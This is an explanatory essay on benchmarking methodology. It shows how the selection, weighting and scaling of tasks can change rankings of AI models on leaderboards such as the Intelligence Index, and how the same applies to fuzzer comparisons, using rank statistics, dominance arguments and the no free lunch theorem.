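# Why no single system wins every task: how the choice of tasks shapes rankings of AI models and fuzzers

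## What do a leaderboard and a fuzzer comparison measure?

Benchmarking means running several systems on the same tasks and comparing their scores. The system can be an AI model, a learning method or a fuzzer, which is a program that looks for bugs by running other software on many generated inputs. A task is any unit of the comparison that yields a score, such as a dataset of questions, a game or a program to test. Readers mostly see the results as a ranking, and a ranking that its publisher keeps up to date on the web is usually called a leaderboard.

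Language models and fuzzers have little in common as technology, but both are general-purpose tools that people rank from a small sample of their possible uses. One prominent AI leaderboard uses nine evaluations to represent everything that people ask of a language model. Fuzzing samples are no larger. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers published between 2012 and 2018 and found that the median number of real-world programs in an evaluation was seven.

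### The steps of a comparison

The organiser of a comparison first picks the systems. In a fuzzing paper these are usually a new fuzzer and an established baseline; 14 of the 32 papers used AFL, a popular open-source fuzzer, as the baseline. The organiser then picks a fixed set of tasks, called the benchmark suite. Before anything runs, the organiser also sets conditions such as how long each run may last, which tools a model may use, which files a fuzzer starts from and what counts as a success.

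Each system then attempts every task, and the results go into a score table with one row per system and one column per task. Often there is no obvious winner, because a system can come first in one column and fifth in the next. The organiser therefore uses a scoring rule to turn each row into a single number, then ranks the systems by that number. The usual rule is the mean, weighted or unweighted, but there are others, such as the mean rank.

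The task mix is the set of tasks in the suite and the weight given to each. The right mix depends on what the ranking is for, so the organiser cannot determine it by measurement.

### An AI leaderboard: the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a leaderboard called the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. Each evaluation is one task and has one column in the score table, although it contains between 40 and 3,000 items.

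| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Items | Attempts per item | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce the files for multi-week business projects | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
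| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source code well enough for its maintainer to accept the change | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do software, system administration and security jobs on a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research workflows on a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
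| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or abstain | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

Most of these evaluations yield a percentage, but the percentages mean different things. On Terminal-Bench, a model gets credit for a task only if it passes every test for that task. AutomationBench-AA allows partial credit, but a model gets zero for an item if it breaks a guardrail (something it must leave intact). AA-Omniscience supplies two numbers, the share of correct answers (weighted 10%) and a measure of how well the model avoids wrong guesses (weighted 5%).

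AA-Briefcase gives its result as an Elo rating rather than a percentage. Elo is a scale from chess that summarises how often one competitor beats another. To fit the rating into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. At the launch of version 5 in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rating of 1812 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the highest on that evaluation. The formula turns 1812 into 0.656, which is worth 9.8 of the 15 points available.

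The overall score is then a weighted average of the evaluation scores. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of language-model designs, calculated that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. The average of the four is 26.05, and the official total was 26.0. Raschka attributes small gaps like this to rounding and to Elo ratings that have changed since Artificial Analysis froze them for the index. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total, though it would be weaker at knowledge work and stronger at science.

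Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the Intelligence Index in November 2026, with 65 points. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. A model can rank first overall without leading every evaluation. When version 5 of the index came out in October, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points but led only three of the nine evaluations, and five other models led the remaining six. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and scored 46 overall.

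The suite also changes. Version 5 dropped three evaluations, added two, and replaced or revised three more. A difference between scores from two versions may therefore come from changes to the suite as well as from the models, so Raschka stores the index version and date with every score.

### How a fuzzer finds a crash

A fuzzer comparison has the same structure, but its tasks are target programs, the software that the fuzzers test. One target that Klees and colleagues used is gif2png, an image converter. A fuzzer testing gif2png starts from a seed corpus, a set of example inputs, which could be a few small GIF files. It puts them in a queue, picks one and mutates it, for example by flipping some bits or overwriting a few bytes with random values. Then it runs gif2png on the altered file and records what happens.

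In coverage-guided fuzzing, the record includes the run's route through the code. A program consists of short blocks of instructions with branches between them, and the fuzzer notes which pairs of blocks ran one directly after the other. If the altered file produced a pair that no earlier file had, the fuzzer keeps the file in the queue to mutate further. Otherwise, it discards the file and picks another.

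This feedback makes random changes productive. Suppose a mutation changes the image's width field, and gif2png enters a branch that handles unusually wide images. AFL keeps that file in its queue. Thousands of mutations later, one of the file's descendants makes gif2png write past the end of its memory buffer and crash. AFL saves the crashing file so that a developer can reproduce the fault, then keeps looking for other crashes. Another fuzzer, libFuzzer, stops at the first crash by default. A run that doesn't stop at a crash continues until a time limit, which Klees and colleagues recommend setting at 24 hours or more.

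Fuzzers differ in how much information they collect. A "black box" fuzzer observes only whether the program crashed, and a "white box" fuzzer also analyses the program's code. Collecting more information makes each test slower, so designers have to balance the number of tests against how well the fuzzer chooses them.

Code coverage is how much of the target program's code the generated inputs have executed. It guides the search and also serves as a score. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues call it the research community's primary measure in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*. Counting bugs would be more natural, but a run finds few of them and at irregular intervals, so the count misses small differences between fuzzers. Coverage, however, levels off in a long run, which makes fuzzers hard to tell apart. The fuzzer with more coverage also may not find more bugs. Klees and colleagues warn that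 the correlation may be weak and prefer to count bugs directly.

### From crashes to unique bugs

Counting bugs directly is hard because a single faulty line can crash the program on thousands of different files, so the evaluator has to work out which crashes share a cause. AFL's built-in method counts a crash as "unique" if the run took a sufficiently different route through the code. Another method, the stack hash, computes a short fingerprint from part of the chain of function calls in progress at the moment of the crash. Crashes with the same fingerprint count as one bug.

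The most reliable way to count bugs is to check which crashes each fix stops. Klees and colleagues fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes names in compiled C++ programs, and then applied the fixes that developers had made since. They counted all the inputs that stopped causing a crash after a particular fix as one bug. AFL's method had labelled 57,142 crashing inputs as unique, but nine fixes stopped all of the crashes.

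Stack hashes came closer, but they could overcount bugs or miss them. A bug that might appear as 500 unique crashes under AFL's method still appeared as about 46 stack hashes on average. About 16% of the hashes from one bug also turned up in crashes from another, so grouping by hash could hide a real bug from the count. Li, Ji and colleagues point out in *UNIFUZZ* that the repair method also has practical limits, because it needs every patched version of the program and each patch must fix exactly one bug.

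Whether researchers count crashes or bugs affects how fuzzers compare. Klees and colleagues ran AFL against AFLFast, a modified version that focuses on rarely used paths through the code. On the program cxxfilt, AFLFast produced many more "unique" crashes. But when they counted actual bugs, AFLFast was only slightly more likely than AFL to find more of them in a given run.

### Why evaluators repeat runs

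A fuzzer draws random numbers at almost every step, so two runs with identical settings can give very different results. Klees and colleagues tested AFL and AFLFast on nm, a program that lists the names in a compiled file. Over 30 runs, the median number of crashing inputs was 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast. But one AFL run found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast run found around 800, so a comparison of those two runs alone would have favored AFL. Nearly three-fifths of the papers in their survey seem to have compared single runs.

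Zhang and colleagues explain why two runs of a fuzzer can differ even when its random numbers are fixed in advance. Fuzzers derived from AFL spend more effort on inputs that the target program processes quickly, and processing times vary slightly with the hardware and the operating system. A tiny delay can therefore change which input the fuzzer picks next, and because every later input is derived from earlier ones, the two runs diverge.

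The remedy is to repeat the runs, which takes a lot of processor time. Zhang and colleagues give the example of testing five fuzzers on 23 target programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours for each combination. This takes 55,200 CPU hours, or more than six years on a single processor. The time required is one practical reason why suites stay small.

Chance also affects AI leaderboards, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Artificial Analysis runs each item three or five times on five of its nine evaluations. It runs each item only once on the other four, but three of those have more than 600 items each, so luck on individual items should largely average out there.

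### Statistics for comparing rankings and runs

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to -1 for exactly opposite ones, and two versions are common.

**Kendall's tau** measures how closely two rankings of the same systems agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If one suite ranks four systems A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, only B and C switch order, so five of the six pairs agree and tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

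**Spearman's rho** depends on how far each system moves between the two rankings. For n systems without ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a system's two positions. In the same example, B and C each move one place, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Squaring the differences gives long moves more weight. If D moved from last place to first and the others kept their order, tau would be 0 and rho would be −0.2.

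Neither number gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. If the first two of ten systems swap places and nothing else changes, tau is still 0.96, even though there is a new winner.

Researchers often use the **Mann-Whitney U test** to compare repeated runs of two fuzzers on one target program. The test pairs every run of one fuzzer with every run of the other and counts the pairs the first fuzzer wins, with a tie counting as half a win. This count is U. The test then gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two fuzzers really performed alike. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant. Suppose fuzzer A finds 12, 15 and 19 bugs in three runs and fuzzer B finds 8, 10 and 14. A wins eight of the nine pairs, so U is 8 and p is 0.20. If A won all nine pairs, p would still be 0.10, so three runs of each fuzzer can never produce a significant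 result in the usual two-sided test. With five runs of each, winning every pair gives a p-value of 0.008.

**Effect size A12** is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one fuzzer beats a randomly chosen run of the other, again counting ties as half. It equals U divided by the number of pairs, so here it is 8/9 = 0.89. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Evaluators need A12 alongside the p-value because, with enough runs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. For example, with 1,000 runs of each fuzzer, an A12 of just 0.53 gives a p-value of about 0.02.

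## Why can the mix of tasks decide who wins?

One system **dominates** another if it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. When an organiser ranks systems by mean score, a dominated system can't finish ahead of the one that dominates it, however the organiser chooses or weights the tasks. It can tie, but only if all the weight falls on tasks where the two score equally. The mix of tasks can therefore change the winner only when no single system dominates all the others.

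Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, describe a hiring committee that scores candidates for aptitude and experience. Call the candidates P, Q and R. P scores 97 for aptitude and 95 for experience, Q scores 99 and 89, and R scores 84 and 94. P beats R on both, so no choice of weights can put R ahead of P. Q beats P on aptitude but loses on experience, so their order depends on the weights. P wins by 96.4 to 96 if aptitude has 70% of the weight, and Q wins by 97 to 96.6 if it has 80%. They tie at 75%.

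Dominance holds only for the tasks in the table. If the committee added an interview and R did better than P in it, P would no longer dominate R.

### The weighted-difference condition

Suppose a suite has T tasks, and task t has weight w_t. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. Let d_t be system A's score on task t minus system B's. Each system's overall score is the weighted sum of its task scores, so A's overall lead over B is the weighted sum of the differences. A ranks above B exactly when

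Σ w_t d_t > 0.

Chen and Jagadish interpret this condition geometrically. Each possible set of weights is a point in space, and the points where A and B tie form a flat boundary, with A ahead on one side and B on the other. The boundaries for all pairs of systems divide the space into regions, and each region has its own ranking. If two sets of weights give the same ranking, so does any average of the two. A ranking can stay the same after a large shift of the weights in one direction but change after a small shift in another, depending on how far away the nearest boundary is in each direction.

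A task affects the ranking only if systems score differently on it. If every system scores 98 on a task, that task doesn't change the order, even if it carries half of the total weight.

With equal weights, every w_t is 1/T. If the organiser replaces one task with another, the gap between the two means changes by (d_new − d_old)/T, where d_old is A's lead on the old task and d_new is its lead on the new one. If scores run from 0 to 100, the difference d_new − d_old is at most 200 points in size, when A goes from winning by 100 to losing by 100. Replacing any one task therefore cannot erase a lead of more than two points in a suite of 100 tasks, but in a suite of four, the lead must exceed 50 points to have the same guarantee.

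When tasks have unequal weights, replacing one changes the gap between two systems' overall scores by that task's weight times the change in the difference between their task scores. In the November ranking of the Intelligence Index, Gemini 4 Carbon was one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Replacing an evaluation that carries 15% of the weight would reverse their order if the new one shifted the difference by about seven points in Opus's favor. Reversing Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead over Gemini in the same way would require a shift of more than 33 points.

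### Three systems on four tasks

In this invented score table, all four tasks have equal weight.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 70 | 56 | 69 |
| C | 72 | 67 | 74 | 64 | 69.25 |

No system beats another on every task. A beats B and C on tasks 1 and 4 but loses to both on tasks 2 and 3. C beats B on every task except task 2, where B is 13 points ahead.

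A's margins over B on the four tasks are 20, −20, −10 and 14. They add up to 4, so A leads by one point in the mean. Without task 1 the sum is −16, and without task 4 it is −10, so dropping either task puts B ahead. In general, dropping a task reverses the order of two systems if the leader's margin on that task is larger than the sum of its margins on all the tasks.

| Task mix | A | B | C | Winner |
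|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks | 70 | 69 | 69.25 | A |
| Without task 1 | 63.3 | 68.7 | 68.3 | B |
| Without task 4 | 70 | 73.3 | 71 | B |
| Tasks 3 and 4 only | 65 | 63 | 69 | C |
| All four, with task 2 counted twice | 68 | 71.2 | 68.8 | B |

Four tasks give 15 possible subsets, counting single tasks and the full set. A wins on seven of them, B on five and C on two, and A and B tie on the subset of tasks 1 and 2. Some subsets may be far closer than others to what a user needs, so A's seven wins don't make it the best system. The number of subsets also grows quickly with the number of tasks, and the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index have 511.

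The organiser can also change the winner by replacing a task or changing the weights. Replacing task 1, where A leads B by 20 points, with a task where A leads by 15 reduces A's overall lead by 5/4 points, which puts B ahead by a quarter of a point. Moving 2.5 percentage points of weight from task 1 to task 2 makes A and B tie at 69.25, and moving any more puts B ahead.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, measures how fragile a lead is by its sign-flip radius, the smallest change in task weights that removes the lead. The radius includes both the weight taken away and the weight added, so for A and B it is 0.05. If A led on every task, no change in weights could remove its lead, and the radius would be infinite.

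In one example, Huang compares two top entries on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents fix problems in real software. Their success rates are 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. The tasks come from several code repositories, and a plain success rate gives the most weight to the repositories with the most tasks. It would also be reasonable to weight every repository equally. Across three agent benchmarks, Huang found that reweighting and statistical uncertainty left the order of close pairs unresolved more often than they reversed it.

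### Which systems can come first?

A system can win overall without leading on any single task. Suppose X scores 90 and 40 on two tasks, Y scores 40 and 90, and Z scores 70 on both. If the tasks are weighted equally, Z wins with an average of 70, while X and Y each average 65.

If Z scored 60 on both tasks, it could not win under any weighting, because one task must have at least half the weight, and the specialist in that task would score at least 65 overall. Yet neither X nor Y dominates Z, because each scores lower than Z on one task. Ruling Z out requires comparing it with a mixture of X and Y.

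A mixture gives each system a share, and the mixture's score on a task is the average of the systems' scores, weighted by those shares. Half X and half Y scores 65, compared with Z's 60, on both tasks. In general, a system can finish first or tie for first under some weighting of the tasks exactly when no mixture of the other systems scores strictly higher than it on every task.

One half of the proof starts with a mixture that beats Z on every task. That mixture also beats Z in the weighted mean, whatever the weights. Its weighted mean is an average of its members' weighted means, so at least one member must also have a higher weighted mean than Z.

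The other half is a result about two-player games that David Pearce published in 1984. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives a geometric proof, which applies here if we treat the systems as one player's options and the tasks as the other's. Each mixture becomes a point whose coordinates are its leads over Z on each task. If no mixture beats Z on every task, none of these points lies in the region where all coordinates are positive. The set of points and that region are both convex (neither has dents or holes), so a flat boundary can separate them. The tilt of the boundary gives a set of task weights under which no system has a higher weighted mean score than Z.

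If the organiser wants every task to have some weight, the slightly stricter condition is that no mixture does at least as well as Z on every task and better on at least one. In the four-task table, each system has the top score on at least one task, so each can win under some weighting.

### Hidden weights

A task's official weight in a suite can be very different from its actual influence. Counting task 2 twice raises its share from 25% to 40% and moves A from first place to last. Adding a near-duplicate of task 2 has almost the same effect but is harder to notice, because the near-duplicate has its own name and official weight.

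*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that two of the 19 image tasks in the VTAB suite use the same computer-generated scenes. In one, a model counts objects, and in the other, it judges distance. A plain mean therefore gives those scenes extra weight. Tasks that use different data can also overlap if they test the same ability. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) looks for this overlap among benchmarks of how well models understand the physical world, by trying to predict the scores on each benchmark from the scores on eleven others. The better the prediction, the less new information the benchmark adds, although it may still be a good representative of the ability they share.

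A task also counts for more if its scores are widely spread, because it then adds larger differences to the totals. Suppose the organiser of the four-task comparison marks task 1 out of 50 instead of 100. The scores become 45, 35 and 36. No system has become better or worse, but A's total falls to 235, against 241 for both B and C. Halving a task's scale affects the ranking in the same way as halving its weight.

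Artificial Analysis makes a choice of this kind when it converts Elo ratings for the Intelligence Index. It divides by 2,000, so a difference of 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase is worth 0.75 points on the index. If it divided by 1,500, the same difference would be worth a full point. Atari games, a common test for programs that learn by trial and error, are a more extreme case. Researchers often express a program's score as a multiple of a human player's. Dehghani and colleagues note that a few games such as Atlantis dominate the mean because programs score orders of magnitude higher than humans on them. Many researchers now report the median instead.

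Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, quantify both effects. They imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work, and they measure the influence of each by its squared correlation with the total score. This is 1 if the two have an exact linear relation and 0 if they have none.

In one version of the example, the three parts are uncorrelated, but publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.78 for publications and only 0.016 for each of the other two. In the other version, the dean has rescaled the scores so that all three have the same variance, but teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, which rescaling does not change. Each of them now has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the total, compared with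 0.23 for publications.

Paruolo and colleagues then studied six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings. The official weights hardly ever matched the parts' actual influence. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights could have given the parts the influence the developers intended, because the parts were too strongly correlated.

Hidden weights don't always change a ranking much, however. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use software tools in long financial tasks, combines nine metrics. A language model judges six of them and an algorithm computes the other three, so the judged metrics have two-thirds of the weight. When the benchmark's developers gave the two groups equal weight, only about 1% of pairs of models changed order (Kendall's tau with the published ranking was 0.974), and the same models made up the top five.

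### A rule that ignores copies

Copies can distort tournaments too, since each opponent is in effect a task. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes three programs that beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors. The first nearly always beats the second, the second nearly always beats the third, and the third nearly always beats the first. Their average results are equal. If a copy of the third program enters, the second has one more opponent it beats, and the first has one more it loses to. The second program now has the best average, although none of the three has changed.

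Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to solve this problem. It treats the score table as a game in which one player chooses systems to maximize the score and the other chooses tasks to minimize it. The task player's best strategy is usually a mix of tasks, and the proportions of that mix become the task weights. Several copies of a task share the weight that one copy would have had.

On the four-task table, the method gives tasks 1 to 4 weights of 0%, 37%, 6% and 57%, and all three systems tie at 65.7. Task 1 gets no weight because it is easier than task 4 for every system. That is a problem if task 1 is the task a user needs most.

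*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes this objection to methods that ignore copies of a task. Such a method prevents the organiser from giving important tasks more weight, and it may base the whole ranking on a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that users of their method may have good reasons to disagree with its weights.

They also applied it to 20 players, including one human, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. In their view, programs did better than the human under ordinary averaging because the suite leans towards games that programs play well and has fewer that test specifically human skills.

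### The no free lunch theorem

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that no search algorithm outperforms another on a suite that contains every possible problem. The proof covers algorithms that look for a good point in a finite search space. A problem is a function f that gives each point a value from a finite set. The algorithm isn't given f. It picks a point, receives its value and uses all the points and values so far to pick the next one, never picking the same point twice. Its score can be any function of the values it has received, such as the highest.

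The theorem is that, for any two algorithms a and b, any number of picks m and any sequence y of m values,

Σ_f P(y | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, b).

The sum runs over all possible problems f, where each problem is a function from the search space to the set of values. P(y | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a's first m picks on problem f return exactly the sequence y. If an algorithm makes no random choices, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, and the sum is the number of problems on which its picks return y. Since the two sums are equal for every sequence, any score has the same average for both algorithms when all problems count equally.

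The smallest interesting case has two points, left and right, each with a value of 0 or 1, which gives four possible problems. The aim is to find a 1. Algorithm L picks the left point first, and algorithm R picks the right point first.

| Problem | Left point | Right point | Better after one pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | R |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | L |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Neither |

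After one pick, each algorithm has found a 1 on two of the four problems. After two picks, each has seen the sequences 0-0, 0-1, 1-0 and 1-1 once, though not on the same problems.

The same thing happens in larger spaces because, when all functions are equally likely, the values seen so far give no information about the rest. An algorithm that has found a 1 at 99 of 100 points still has an even chance of finding a 0 at the last one. No method of choosing the next point can therefore do better than choosing at random.

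If a score table had one equally weighted column for every possible problem, every algorithm would have the same mean score, so the weighted sum of differences between any two algorithms would be zero. With other weights, the sum can be positive or negative. Wolpert and Macready likewise describe an algorithm's performance as depending on how well the algorithm is "aligned" with the probabilities of the problems it will face.

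The result can look absurd. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two algorithms that search for a low value, one by moving downhill and the other by moving uphill. Over all possible problems, the downhill algorithm's wins and losses cancel out when each is weighted by its size.

Wolpert had earlier proved similar theorems for learning methods. Researchers often choose between two such methods by cross-validation, testing both on data held back from training and keeping the one that does better. Keeping the one that does *worse* would work equally well on new cases, averaged over every pattern that could have produced the data. Wolpert argues that a preference for cross-validation depends on an assumption about the world, even though hardly anyone disputes it.

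### What the theorem does not rule out

The average in the theorem includes a vast number of problems that nobody faces in practice. In most of them, the value at one point is unrelated to the value at the next. Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems practitioners face are certainly not all equally likely, and Wolpert calls the equal weighting a tool for proving other results.

If problem 2 never occurs in the two-point example, L dominates R, because it does at least as well on each of the three remaining problems and better on problem 3. The theorem still holds for the full set of four. Similarly, one AI model could be the best on every task that people care about and do worse than others only on tasks that nobody wants done.

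Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a smaller set of equally likely problems, all algorithms have the same average performance if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the values of any problem in the set among the points always gives a problem that is also in the set. Problems 2 and 3 above are shuffled versions of each other, so a set that contains only one of them is not closed under permutation.

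Few sets of problems are closed under permutation. With four points and two possible values, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets are. The share shrinks extremely fast as the search space grows. Realistic sets are unlikely to meet the condition because their problems have structure. For example, a limit on how sharply values can differ between neighboring points is enough to break it, since shuffling could put the highest value beside the lowest.

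If this condition fails, one algorithm can be better than another on average, but it isn't guaranteed to be. Wolpert and Macready stress that knowing a class of problems has some structure is no reason to prefer a particular algorithm. The designer has to know what the structure is and build the algorithm to exploit it. They also consider results on a few sample problems poor grounds for predicting how an algorithm will do on others.

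Two algorithms with the same average performance can also win on very different numbers of problems. One may beat the other by a little on many problems and lose badly on a few. So even over all possible problems, a user who mainly wants to avoid very bad results could have a reason to prefer one of them.

The theorem also ignores running time. It counts only distinct picks, whereas fuzzer comparisons usually set a time limit. A fuzzer that runs the same tests as another in half the time could be ahead on every target program without contradicting the theorem. White box fuzzers also differ from the theorem's algorithms because they analyse the target's code as well as testing inputs.

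We therefore need evidence to tell whether systems have crossing strengths on real tasks, with each ahead on some and behind on others. Dehghani and colleagues found a clear case in the Long Range Arena, a suite that compares language-model designs meant to handle long inputs efficiently. Across five tasks, four different models came first, and the model with the best overall score won none of them. Strengths don't always cross this much, and there is evidence that a general capability lies behind many AI scores.

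## How much do AI leaderboards change when the tasks change?

In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues tested how the choice of tasks affects model rankings on four benchmark suites that were popular at the time. They took the scores of many models on every task in a suite, ranked the models on different subsets of those tasks, and compared the rankings. The scores stayed the same, so any change in the rankings came from the choice of tasks.

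### Four suites from 2021

SuperGLUE consists of eight tasks that test language understanding. Dehghani and colleagues used scores from about 55 models, most of them variants of the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. They ranked the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one ranking, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another in their top three.

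Of the 55 models, 49 never came first on any set of four tasks. In a closer comparison of a few designs on a sample of task combinations, four each came first at least once, but three others never made the top five. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that suites are fairly good at filtering out designs that do badly on most tasks.

In a comparison of 32 models on VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, twelve different models came first on at least one task. The ranking on a single task had an average Kendall's tau of about 0.60 with the full ranking, which means that about 80% of pairs were in the same order. A few tasks, including judging distances in computer-generated scenes, had a negative correlation, so models that ranked high overall tended to rank low on them. A different model won each of VTAB's three groups of tasks: natural photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and the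 structure of a scene.

BigBird ranked first overall among the eleven Transformer designs in the Long Range Arena without leading on any single task. The next table shows the top three after Dehghani and colleagues left out one of the five tasks.

| Task left out | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |
| Text classification | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |
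| Document retrieval | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |
| ListOps (nested operations on lists) | Sparse Transformer | Performer | BigBird |
| Path-finding in images | Transformer | BigBird | Longformer |

Two of these four omissions changed which design ranked first. Dehghani and colleagues list 26 task combinations, including single tasks and the full suite. BigBird won nine of them, and six other designs won the rest.

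The fourth suite, RL Unplugged, is for methods that learn to act from recorded data alone. Dehghani and colleagues compared seven methods on 46 Atari games and nine simulated control tasks. The tau between the ranking on a single game and the ranking by median score on all the games averaged about 0.49, which means about five of the 21 pairs of methods were in the opposite order. The average for the control tasks was similar, at about 0.54.

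Comparing a whole suite with a single task is an extreme test, since few organisers would cut a suite that far. Counting winners also doesn't show how far apart their scores were. Many of the SuperGLUE models differed only in technical details, so their scores were probably close. The Long Range Arena result is harder to dismiss, because an organiser could easily have included four of those tasks and left out the fifth. Such decisions can matter for years, since reviewers often expect results on established suites.

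### One number for general capability

If a single ability determined every score, the model with the most of it would come first under any task mix. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a formula based on this idea to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

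As long as every slope α_b is positive, a model with a higher C_m gets a higher predicted score on every benchmark. The ranking of models can therefore change between benchmarks only when actual scores differ from the predicted ones.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Its mean squared error over all the scores was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical error of about ten percentage points.

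An error of that size matters little when two models are far apart. Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty halfway between them, the formula predicts scores of 37% and 63%. But the ten most capable models in the data were all within about 0.2 units of one another, and with a slope of 1 their predicted scores would differ by at most five percentage points. A steeper slope would separate them more, but a single capability estimate is still a poor guide to which of them will score highest on a particular benchmark.

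Some of the formula's errors also differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the developers had focused on different abilities.

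Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses much the same data with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave broadly similar positive weights to the main benchmarks. The second, which was only borderline significant, was higher for models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

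Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, offers two explanations for the large first component. One is that a single ability improves performance on everything. The other is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters for rankings because, if the second explanation is right, scores could become less correlated whenever developers choose to specialise. Epoch AI considers the Claude profile slight evidence for the second explanation.

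Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this pattern in most generations of Claude, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing.

The capability estimates also depend on which benchmarks are included, and near-duplicate benchmarks again get extra weight. When Ho and colleagues refit the formula 100 times after dropping benchmarks at random, the median estimated pace of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 originally. This is reassuring about the trend, but two models can swap places without affecting it.

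Model rankings can differ between benchmarks even when the scores share a very strong common component. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that one component explained 95% of the variation in a set of cybersecurity scores. Yet two benchmarks that both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities ranked the same ten models very differently, with a tau of 0.29. Some models moved by five places. The two benchmarks also extract and score answers differently, so the tasks may not explain all of the disagreement.

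### Giving every model the same preparation

Rankings of image-recognition models used to carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, according to *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026). Models that did better on ImageNet, the standard test made up of labelled photographs, usually did better on other image datasets too. In 2024, Salaudeen and Hardt found that the ImageNet ranking held even on ImageNot, a dataset of the same size with very different contents.

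Researchers normally train image models of that kind on examples from a dataset before testing them on it. They usually test language models without this step, and developers have trained those models on different and often secret mixtures of data. One model may have seen far more material resembling a particular benchmark than another. Its high score could then reflect better preparation for that test, and its rank could drop on a different benchmark.

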